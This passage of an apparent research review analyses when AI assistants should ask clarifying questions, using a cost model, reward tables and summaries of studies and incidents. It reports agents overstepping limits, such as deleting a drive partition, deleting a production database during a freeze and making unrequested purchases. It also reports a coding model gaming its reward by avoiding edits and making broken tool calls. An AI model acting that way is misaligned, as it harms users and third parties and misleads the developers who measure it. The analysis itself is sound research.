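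Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 of the old single-message requests on four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good news about $p$, but the invisibility of the remaining failures is weak evidence about $d$ because no user replied to the new answers.

Users may also be least likely to notice the most harmful mistakes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate described failures by how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, the more serious participants rated a failure, the less easy they tended to think it would be to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Taking a consequential action without asking was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. They rated asking when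 told to proceed among the least serious, at 1.93 on a scale of 1 to 5.

If those ratings are accurate, $d$ is lowest where $L$ is highest, and the score errs most where a question would help most. But they are only ratings of written scenarios, and 14 to 17 people judged each kind. Participants who had experienced a failure found it less serious and easier to notice than those who had only read about it.

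### Costs outside the conversation

So far $L$ has included only what happens between the user and the assistant. In the example with 15 seconds for a question and 30 for a correction, guessing was the better choice. Now suppose that a wrong guess also sends notices to twelve colleagues, who each lose ten seconds to them. $L$ rises from 30 seconds to 150, although the number of turns stays the same. The expected time lost by guessing rises from 12 seconds to 60, so the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure.

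*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented incidents in which an AI system failed the people using or encountering it. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. "Find" can mean "look for" or "go and get", and one question would have settled which he meant. Judged by its turn count, the conversation would look short and successful.

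An irreversible mistake can even take fewer turns than a reversible one, because the user has nothing to gain from further messages. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. $L$ was very large, but $k$, the number of turns spent on repair, could have been close to zero.

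When an action harms someone other than the user, that person has no part in the conversation. An agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and, when asked to undo this, reported that it could not restore the member's place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user, so an effort survey sent to the user would not have recorded the loss.

Other mistakes come to light only after the score is final. The coding agent of the software company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked the people it should have let in and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. If a user comes back a week later to fix a mistake like this, the log may well record a new task, and a quick fix then counts as a second success for the assistant.

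These are reported incidents, so they don't show how often such things happen, and a question would not have prevented all of them. Wang and colleagues also describe a coding agent from the company Replit that violated clear instructions by deleting a production database during an explicit freeze on changes.

### Objections and refusals

The same rule applies to pushback, except that the probability is now $q$, the chance that the user's plan is mistaken. If going ahead with a mistaken plan does harm $L$, the assistant should object when $qL$ exceeds the inconvenience of the extra turn. In the earlier example of the supplier's contract that lapses on Monday, a warning before moving the call is worth the user's time even if $q$ is only 20%.

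The score rarely reflects that. If the assistant moves the call without comment, it completes the task in one turn and scores 19 points. If it mentions the contract first and then does as she decides, it scores 18. A user who makes an ambiguous request knows which meeting she meant and may spot a wrong guess, but this user believes her plan is sound, so she will probably report success, and $d$ is close to zero when the conversation ends. A satisfaction rating might be somewhat higher if she is grateful for the warning straight away.

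If a refusal is logged as a failed task after one turn, the assistant scores −1 instead of the 19 it would have scored by complying. That is a loss of 20 points, compared with one point for a question or an objection. Refusing is usually useful because it prevents harm, often to a third party. Unless the developer adds a term for that harm, a refusal can never score higher than compliance that the user counts as a success.

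### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that a question always resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability $s$, and the assistant otherwise guesses as before, asking is worthwhile when $s(1-p)L$ exceeds $c$. Under the 20-point reward, at 60% confidence and with every mistake noticed, $s$ only has to exceed 12.5%, so even a question that will probably fail can be worth asking. At the same confidence, if turns are the only cost and repair takes three of them, $s$ has to exceed 83%.

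A clear question can still be useless. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses the example of someone who asks the size of "that jacket" in a room full of jackets. Asking about colour won't help if every jacket is black. In the paper's tests, the model can either name the object it thinks the user means or ask about one attribute of the object, at a penalty of 0.1. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) count the answer that follows a question as wrong if the question doesn't address the ambiguity. They prefer a direct answer when it does as well as a question.

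Users may also leave when they get a question instead of a result. Under the 20-point reward, each departure scores −1, so if a fraction $a$ of users leave, asking scores an average of $18 - 19a$. If users notice every mistake, asking still beats a guess that is right 60% of the time until 37% of users leave. If they notice only half, the limit falls to 16%. The reward also gives the same score to a user who leaves after a question and a user whose wrong meeting was moved, although the first user's calendar is still intact.

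Users who stay may answer vaguely, which lowers $s$. Ta and colleagues include simulated users who are uncertain, go off topic or contradict themselves, and deduct points from the assistant when this happens. That seems harsh if the question was good, and an assistant trained on such a score might learn not to ask difficult users questions.

The most important assumption is probably that the assistant knows $p$. In practice it has only its own estimate, and overestimating $p$ can lose far more points than underestimating it. With the 20-point reward again, and every mistake noticed, an assistant that is 97% sure of its guess but right only 60% of the time will guess and earn 11 points, 7 fewer than if it had asked. One that is 60% sure but right 97% of the time will ask and earn 18 points, 0.4 fewer than if it had guessed.

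Dong and colleagues found that the confidence of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their accuracy reasonably well when they guessed animals, but less well when they diagnosed illnesses, where a right answer was worth ten times as much. The method still equalled or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. With a penalty of 0.2 points per question, Gemini scored −0.96 in the guessing game using this method, but would have scored 0 by never asking anything.

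## How training on single replies discourages clarifying questions

A clarifying question helps only once the user has answered it, but most preference training compares replies before that happens. A rater reads a request and two candidate replies, then marks the better one. For the Friday request, one candidate might be "I've moved your budget review to next Friday at 10" and the other "The budget review or the supplier call?" The first reply looks finished, but the rater never sees the assistant move the correct event after the user answers the second.

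### Scoring a question too early

The 20-point reward shows how much it matters when scoring happens. Suppose again that a guess is right 60% of the time and a wrong guess fails the task.

| When scoring happens | Penalty per turn | Guessing | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | None | 12 | 0 |
| After one turn | 1 point | 11 | −1 |
| Once the user has answered and the assistant has acted | None | 12 | 20 |
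| Once the user has answered and the assistant has acted | 1 point | 11 | 18 |

If scoring happens after one turn, the penalty doesn't affect whether guessing or asking scores higher, because both have used the same number of turns. Guessing scores higher whenever the assistant's confidence in its guess is above zero. A developer who dropped the penalty but kept scoring single replies would therefore still train the assistant to guess. Raters may favour the guess by more than the table suggests, since they don't know which meeting the user meant and may give full marks for moving the wrong one.

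Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, write down what standard preference training aims for:

$$\pi^{\text{RLHF}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\{\theta,q\}\sim\text{lab}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[\,U(\theta,q,a)\,]$$

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the best-known form of preference training. The policy $\pi$ is the assistant's way of choosing replies, $\theta$ is the user's goal, $q$ the request, $a$ the reply, and $U$ the reply's usefulness. The formula covers only the usefulness of one reply, while users care about the usefulness of the whole conversation. The label "lab" means that the goals and requests come from rating sessions, and raters may not want what users want.

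Herlihy and colleagues also looked at how GPT-4 handled incomplete requests. They had a language model label 600 requests from a public dataset, and it labelled more than 23% of them severely underspecified, including one for places to park near 72nd Street. GPT-4 mostly answered directly, however much information was missing. Rating single replies would produce that behaviour, but so would other causes, and the researchers present their explanation as a conjecture.

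### Questions in early preference data

Some of the early evidence comes from preference ratings. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferred and dispreferred replies, and found a question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. If both groups are the same size, a reply with a question was the preferred one about 43% of the time, which is a clear but modest tilt against questions.

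The count includes every kind of question, from a necessary clarification to a closing "Would you like more detail?" A language model, not a person, judged the replies in UltraFeedback, so the tilt against questions doesn't depend on impatient human raters.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They saved ten versions during training and had each write the supporter's next message at many points in real emotional-support conversations, so they could check whether the model clarified where the human supporter had.

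Agreement with the human supporters fell during training, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement on clarifying questions. Agreement measures whether the questions come in the right places, not how many there are. The share of messages with a clarifying question was 0.47% before DPO and 0.93% after it, but the margins of error are too wide to show whether the share changed. Human supporters asked clarifying questions in 3.05% of their messages.

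A set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on human ratings provides somewhat better evidence that preference training makes questions less frequent. Shaikh and colleagues counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see" together, and found that these became 12.1% less frequent on average after direct preference optimization (DPO). The 2023 results are therefore stronger evidence that preference training leads to badly placed questions than that it leads to fewer questions.

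### Rating replies after the user has answered

If the problem is that replies are scored too early, an obvious remedy is to score them after the final answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with ambiguous factual questions that people had typed into Google. For each accepted answer to a question, they simulated one user who wanted that answer. The model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer as candidate replies. The simulated users replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave each user a final answer. The candidate that led to the most users getting the answer they wanted became the preferred reply.

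If a clarifying question and a direct answer would help the same number of users, the direct answer is preferred. In the Friday example, if 60 of 100 users mean the budget review, asking helps all 100 and moving the review helps only 60, so the assistant should ask. If all 100 mean the budget review, the assistant should move it without asking. This rule is close to the mildest possible penalty on extra turns, since a question is preferred if it helps even one more user. With the 20-point reward, a question has to help more than five additional users in 100.

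Zhang and colleagues measured results with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of accepted answers it finds. They compared their labels with those of a standard reward model, a program trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences to score replies.

| Base model | F1 with single-turn preferences | F1 with preferences set after the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
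| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a consistent gain of 4–5%. All the models in the table asked a question every time, so the gain comes from better questions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version averaged 1.12 turns before training on the delayed preferences and 1.56 afterwards, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. It asked more even though ties went to the direct answer. However, they didn't train a comparable model on single-turn preferences, so the result doesn't show how many questions such preferences remove. The model was poor at recognizing ambiguity. Its decisions to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often.

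### Looking further ahead with CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extended the idea from factual questions to longer tasks: editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. They score a whole conversation $t$ against the user's goal $g$ as

$$R^*(t \mid g) = R_{\text{ext}}(t,g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\,1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

$R_{\text{ext}}$ measures task success, for example whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the tokens the user has to read and write. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for how interactive the assistant was. For code and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 200 tokens lower the reward by 0.1 and the penalty reaches its limit at 2,000 tokens. For documents, which are long anyway, $\lambda$ is one-fifth as large.

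During training, a reply's reward is the average of $R^*$ over three sampled continuations of the conversation, each at most two further turns long. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with instructions to be vague at first and put in little effort. A clarifying question can therefore raise the reply's reward by leading to a better result later.

For one coding request from their tests, the choice of reward changes which of two replies scores higher. The user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies a complete program that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. The other reply asks about the user's preferences before writing any code.

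| Reward | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A language model rates the helpfulness of the single reply | Prefers the complete program |
| Task success so far | Gives both zero, since the program is wrong and the question isn't an answer |
| Task success so far, plus the token and interactivity terms | Slightly prefers the question |
| The same terms, looking two or three turns ahead | Strongly prefers the question |

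Wu and colleagues compared these rewards more systematically on document editing. They trained some versions to look one, two or three turns ahead and others to consider only the immediate reply. The versions that looked ahead produced documents closer to the target, used fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity. Looking further ahead generally helped more, but the simulations required more computation, so the researchers chose two turns.

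One of the short-sighted versions had the same token penalty and interactivity term as the versions that looked ahead, and it still did worse. This suggests that a short horizon does more damage than an efficiency term, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the instructions for the interactivity judge reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so questions raise the reward directly as well as through their results. Second, the penalty counts tokens, not turns. A question like "The budget review or the supplier call?" adds little to a token penalty, but a turn penalty would be as large for that question as for a page of code.

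The finished model asked more clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues tested the version they had trained on coding, without further training, on questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. The shares below are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
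| CollabLLM, the same model after training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

Necessary and unnecessary questions both roughly tripled. Training seems to have made the model more willing to ask without making it much better at judging when a question was needed. Other rewards can also make a model ask too many questions, as the coding-tool company Cursor found with its own.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model. People using CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the prompted model. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", while another said the original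 "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

The time saving is good evidence that training an assistant to ask better questions can reduce user effort. The study can't show whether such questions also reduce the number of turns, because every participant had to take at least eight. That rule may have helped CollabLLM, since an assistant that could have produced a decent draft in two turns couldn't benefit from finishing early. Questions are also particularly useful in writing tasks, because people often work out what they want to say while answering them.

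### How often models ask

The models in these training experiments were small, but the best-known commercial models of the time were not much more likely to ask clarifying questions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% compared with when the models got the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces were in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

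On coding and maths, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of that gap may arise because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a model that succeeds on its first attempt may appear to have waited until the end. On the other four tasks, models mostly attempted an answer on the first turn.

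The 39% drop doesn't measure the effect of missing questions, because the simulated user went on revealing information whether or not the assistant asked for it, and the models often failed to use it. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions, 59.1 when they were split across messages, and 76.6 when they were split but the user repeated everything in a final message. About half the loss therefore came from poor use of what the user had already said. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers, which is a good reason for assistants not to guess first and correct later.

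*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten models chose between asking a clarifying question and answering, using 6,120 simulated conversations that all opened with an ambiguous request. Accuracy on the opening request ranged from 53% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 89% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Most models did worse later, when the simulated user had replied vaguely, changed the subject or contradicted themselves. By the third turn, GPT-4.1 had dropped from 78% to 56%, and o3 from 72% to 41%.

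Luo and colleagues call this a consistent bias towards asking too little, but "consistent" seems too strong because some of the same models also asked too much. After the user had given a precise answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice only 37% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49%, so they usually asked again when they should have answered. Qwen 2.5 7B made the right choice in 97% of these cases, but it did so by answering almost regardless of what the user said. A single average can make two models with opposite faults look alike, and the three averages Luo and colleagues report here are 75%, 72% and 58%.

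Newer agents differ even more in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks in a simulated company and a tool for asking the user questions. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The sessions covered only seven basic tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work. All three developers have since released newer models.

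Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too often. That is hard to judge from the 52% alone, because every task had something missing but some gaps don't matter. *LHAW* (2026), the collection they drew their tasks from, sorts gaps into those that cause failure, those that lead to a valid but unintended result, and those that agents get past without help. In one set of 100 tasks, the split was 31, 34 and 35. If the office tasks had a similar mix, asking in about half of the sessions might be reasonable.

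The timing of the questions was a clearer problem. When the models did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task on average, and Claude 50%. To measure how much delay reduces success, Gulati and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the user volunteered the missing information at a fixed point. The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds on a set of tasks that involve calling software tools.

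| When the information arrives | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce has to ask almost immediately. If it doesn't know which data to use, it can often find out by exploring, so a delay does less harm. Very late information about the data was worse than none, perhaps because the agent had to rework a nearly finished job. A turn count would not show these differences, because a question adds one turn whether the agent asks it at the start or halfway through, when it may already have wasted dozens of steps.

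Coding tests from 2026 also find weaknesses in the questions models ask. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models incomplete programming requirements and checks whether they ask about what is missing, and how soon. Every model did poorly. Letting models reason at length before replying could improve their code but did not reliably improve their questions. *CONTRA* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test agents that run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini, and mixes 80 complete tasks with 419 incomplete ones. Any question about a complete task lowers an agent's precision score, a sensible safeguard because an agent that always asks would otherwise look better than it is.

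### Other reasons why assistants rarely ask

Besides single-reply rating, a preference among raters for long replies may also discourage clarifying questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to choose the longer of two replies. A clarifying question is usually a single sentence, so it could be rated below a full answer even if the rater had thought about the next turn. Removing the preference for length might not lead to more questions. The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias can push training towards another, and it notes that human raters also reward sycophantic replies. CollabLLM's results suggest that length is at most part of the explanation, since the short-sighted version with a token penalty still did worse than the versions that looked ahead.

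A shortage of examples could have the same effect before any rating takes place. Models usually learn to hold a conversation by imitating samples, and Shaikh and colleagues found that only 11.83% of the samples in UltraChat, a widely used collection, contained any question from the assistant. Better examples can help. The training in *Found in Conversation* (2026) includes replies that hold off answering while information is missing, and it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions like those of Laban and colleagues. Accuracy reached 70.1% when the model itself had written the waiting replies, so it could already write them and mainly had to learn to use them. Some of the gain may come from another part of the training, which improves the final answer.

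Benchmarks can discourage questions even without a rater. Most give the model a complete instruction and score its first reply, so a question counts as a failure. If a developer uses such scores to choose between models, asking can never be the better choice, as in the first two rows of the 20-point table. *ClarEval* (2026) tries to correct this by removing or blurring details in problems from HumanEval, a standard coding test, and scoring how well the model asks about them. Its prompt tells the model to ask when something is missing, so the results reflect what a model can do on request. Laban and colleagues gave no such instruction because they wanted to see the model's default behaviour.

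That difference matters because a model that fails to ask may have noticed the gap and answered anyway, which is what a bias in training would produce, or it may not have noticed. One way to tell is to instruct the model to ask, or to show it an example dialogue, as Ta and colleagues do in RegretBench. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. Clarifying questions rose from none to about 1%, but they came in the wrong places, and agreement with the humans was slightly worse than chance.

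GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this is weak evidence about what current models can recognize. But it suggests that a developer who changes only the reward may get more questions without getting the right ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied 700 underspecified software tasks, treats what to ask as a separate problem that depends on which missing information affects the result and whether the user can supply it. Someone who reports a bug can usually describe what went wrong but may not know which file the agent should change.

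## When assistants ask too much, and what questions do to users

Training can also make an assistant ask too much, and then some pressure to reduce the number of turns is useful. A clear example is Composer, a coding model that Cursor trains partly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before releasing it again.

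### Why Composer asked instead of editing

Part of Composer's reward in training depended on its edits to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward. Earlier, Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer had similarly learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

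Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula for the reward, but a simple version with invented numbers shows why it favoured questions. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a reply with no edit earns 0. The table compares this with the 20-point reward from the restaurant benchmark, scored after a single turn.

| Reply | 20-point reward after one turn | Invented reward for edits |
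|---|---|---|
| Right guess or good edit | 19 | 1 |
| Wrong guess or bad edit | −1 | −1 |
| Clarifying question | −1 | 0 |

The 20-point reward again favours guessing. Under the reward for edits, a question scores better than a bad edit, so the assistant should ask whenever the user is more likely to reject the edit than to keep it. Neither reward measures whether the question was useful.

The incentive to ask should disappear once the user has answered, because the edit is then more likely to be right. For Composer it never disappeared, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to a quirk in the reward. With the invented numbers, the incentive would also persist on a task so hard that no answer raises the chance of a good edit above 50%, and the assistant could keep asking for as long as the user kept answering.

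A penalty on turns would lower the score for each extra question, but it would not make a risky edit worth attempting, since the edit takes a turn too. The developer also has to count a conversation that ends without an edit as a failure. If that conversation lost 1 point, as a bad edit does, even an edit with a 40% chance of success would score better on average than never making one. Cursor still wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, so a reward that eliminated questions would have been a poor solution.

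In Cursor's A/B tests of an improved Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before users get a response, fell by 10.3%. A model that avoided difficult edits by asking questions might also improve all three figures. The few edits it made would be safe ones that users kept, users would have less broken code to complain about, and a question takes less time to write than an edit. Nothing suggests that Composer's gains came about this way, but the three figures could not have ruled it out, so Cursor needed to track the rate of editing separately.

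### What people do after answering a question

Even a useful question may lead people to check the answer that follows less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each used an assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a group dinner. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before giving its plan, and gave the other half the plan straight away.

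Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference the user had not yet stated. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be in place within a week, but the user could choose between installing it and having someone else do it. The assistant asked about the user's preference in two of the three parts and always followed the answers. For the remaining part, it picked a preference at random.

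Each person saw three plans. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People could catch the mistake by comparing the plan with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen. They then either accepted the plan unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

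| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| All plans accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Trials with a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Average time reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Some of the fall in follow-up requests is a benefit. Requests for a different option based on personal preference fell from 19% of trials to 11%, as they should when the assistant has already asked what people prefer. People were also right to accept more of the correct plans.

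However, acceptance of flawed plans rose almost as much, by 13 percentage points compared with 15 for correct ones. The questions made people more willing to accept a plan without making them noticeably better at telling a good plan from a bad one. Out of every 100 plans, people who had answered questions accepted about 35 flawed ones, compared with 26 in the other group. Those numbers are high because two thirds of the plans were flawed by design, but an assistant that makes fewer mistakes could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

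A developer who counted follow-up messages would see 14 fewer per 100 plans and might well conclude that the questions had improved the plans. The satisfaction ratings would support that conclusion, but neither measure would show that people had accepted nine more flawed plans. People may send fewer follow-ups because the work is better, because they are checking it less, or for both reasons, as seems to have happened here.

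A turn count would favour the version of the assistant that asked no questions, and would also miss the flawed plans. If every request had led to one more reply, the plans without questions would have taken an average of 1.54 turns. The plans with questions would have taken 2.40, even if the assistant had asked both questions in one message, because the questions added far more turns than they saved.

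The extra acceptance occurred mostly in the parts of the plan the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of plans with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% of plans with a mistake in the part it hadn't asked about. In their requests, they also identified mistakes in the parts it had asked about less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic may feel settled once the assistant has asked about it, or that people look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions and the personalized answers always came together.

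The same thing could happen with the Friday request. Suppose the user asks for a slot after 10, and the assistant asks which meeting she means. She answers "the supplier call", and it moves the call to 9. She can see at once that it moved the right meeting, and she may not check anything else. An assistant should therefore check its work especially carefully on the points it has asked about, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

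This also complicates the earlier calculation of when to ask, which assumed that the assistant makes no mistakes after asking a question. If some mistakes remain and users notice fewer of them, a score based on users' reactions will overrate asking as well as guessing. People said they had noticed 40% of the planted mistakes after questions and 50% without questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

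The evidence that people accepted more and spent less time checking is stronger, although they were judging plans they would never have to carry out. People choosing a real apartment might read more carefully, and the results could also differ for mistakes that are harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that they could have caught by opening a source.

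### Good questions and poor ones

Satisfaction also depends on what the assistant asks. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people use a search engine that could show a question with clickable answers above the results. Choosing an answer started a new search. When the task was to find information about Bellevue, Washington, a good question was which Bellevue the person meant, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

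The table gives averages per session for people who saw no questions, only poor ones or only good ones.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Searches | Relevant results found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 67 seconds |
| Only poor | 3.00 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 69 seconds |
| Only good | 3.65 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 90 seconds |

If each search counts as a turn, good questions nearly doubled the number of turns. The sessions also took longer, but people found relevant results at a rate about 20% higher than without questions. Ranking by turn count would put these sessions last, although their users were the most satisfied. The numbers are only suggestive, because the study used just four search tasks and the differences in behaviour between the first and last rows weren't statistically significant.

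People can often recognize a poor question and ignore it. They clicked an answer to 76 of the 297 poor questions and 151 of the 239 good ones. Ignoring a question is easy on a search page because the results are already visible underneath. A poor question probably does more harm in chat, when the assistant replies with only a question and gives the user no results.

A poor question may also affect the rest of the session. Average satisfaction was 3.33 in sessions where one good question followed another, and 3.04 where a good question followed a poor one. A later good question seems to help, but not enough to make up for the poor one.

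Studies disagree about mediocre questions. In the Bellevue task, one mediocre question was whether the person needed information about Bellevue, Nebraska. People who saw only mediocre questions gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.63, nearly the same as for good questions. But *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of search, found that mediocre and poor questions were both harmful, and that people might do better with no questions than with either kind. An assistant that can't reliably produce good questions should ask fewer, and a penalty on turns would encourage this. The same penalty also applies to good questions, though, so the reward has to include the benefit of the answer too. CollabLLM's reward did, and its users finished sooner than people whose assistant was simply prompted to ask questions.

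### How many questions people will answer

People will answer more questions than a typical chat assistant is likely to ask, at least when they are paid and the questions are easy. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), Zou, Kanoulas and Liu gave each participant a product from Amazon to study and then hid it. The system tried to identify the product by asking whether various words were relevant to it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and could stop at any time.

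In one version of the study, the system ignored participants' mistakes and used the correct answer from the product description. In the other, it used whatever answer they gave.

| Result | System used correct answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
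| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People answered about twice as many questions in the second version, but they were more often tired or annoyed, and fewer found the system helpful. The number of questions people answer is therefore a bad measure of how many they are happy to answer. When asked how many they were happy to answer, about half of the participants in the first version said 6 to 10. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports another experiment, in which 21 paid workers answered an average of 15 questions per product. About 71% of them said they were willing to answer between 10 and 20.

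These figures are probably close to an upper limit. The participants had nothing else to do, and the questions required almost no thought. The median answer took about five seconds in the first version and four in the second, so 14 questions add up to roughly a minute. One open question about the purpose of a report could take as long, but a count of turns would treat the 14 quick questions as 14 times the burden.

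People also give wrong answers. In Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's study, 17% of answers contradicted the product description in the first version and 12% in the second, and about 10% in each were "not sure". That left 73% and 78% correct, both below the 83% that a question needed in the earlier example, which counted only turns and assumed that a repair took three. Someone choosing between her own two meetings will surely make fewer mistakes, but these error rates may matter when an assistant asks about technical details the user only half understands.

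### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Records of real use can show whether agents ask too often in practice, but two studies from 2026 disagree even on the basic comparison. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

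*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in logs that open-source developers had agreed to make public. The collection covers several agents and had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising given Anthropic's results.

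Differences between the users may explain part of the gap. The public logs come from early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code. Anthropic's figures cover far more people, but only up to early 2026. The studies may also have counted different things. Anthropic had Claude sort its reasons for stopping, and these were the five most common:

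| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third and fourth rows are clearly clarifying questions as defined here. The first may be one if the choice depends on what the user wants, but a request for approval is not. A change in how often an agent stops is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how often it clarifies requests.

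Even a turn count may miss these questions. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and in the public logs a question asked this way does not end the turn. It is a step, like reading a file, so an agent could question its user repeatedly within a single turn. A developer who wants to limit interruptions would have to count these questions separately.

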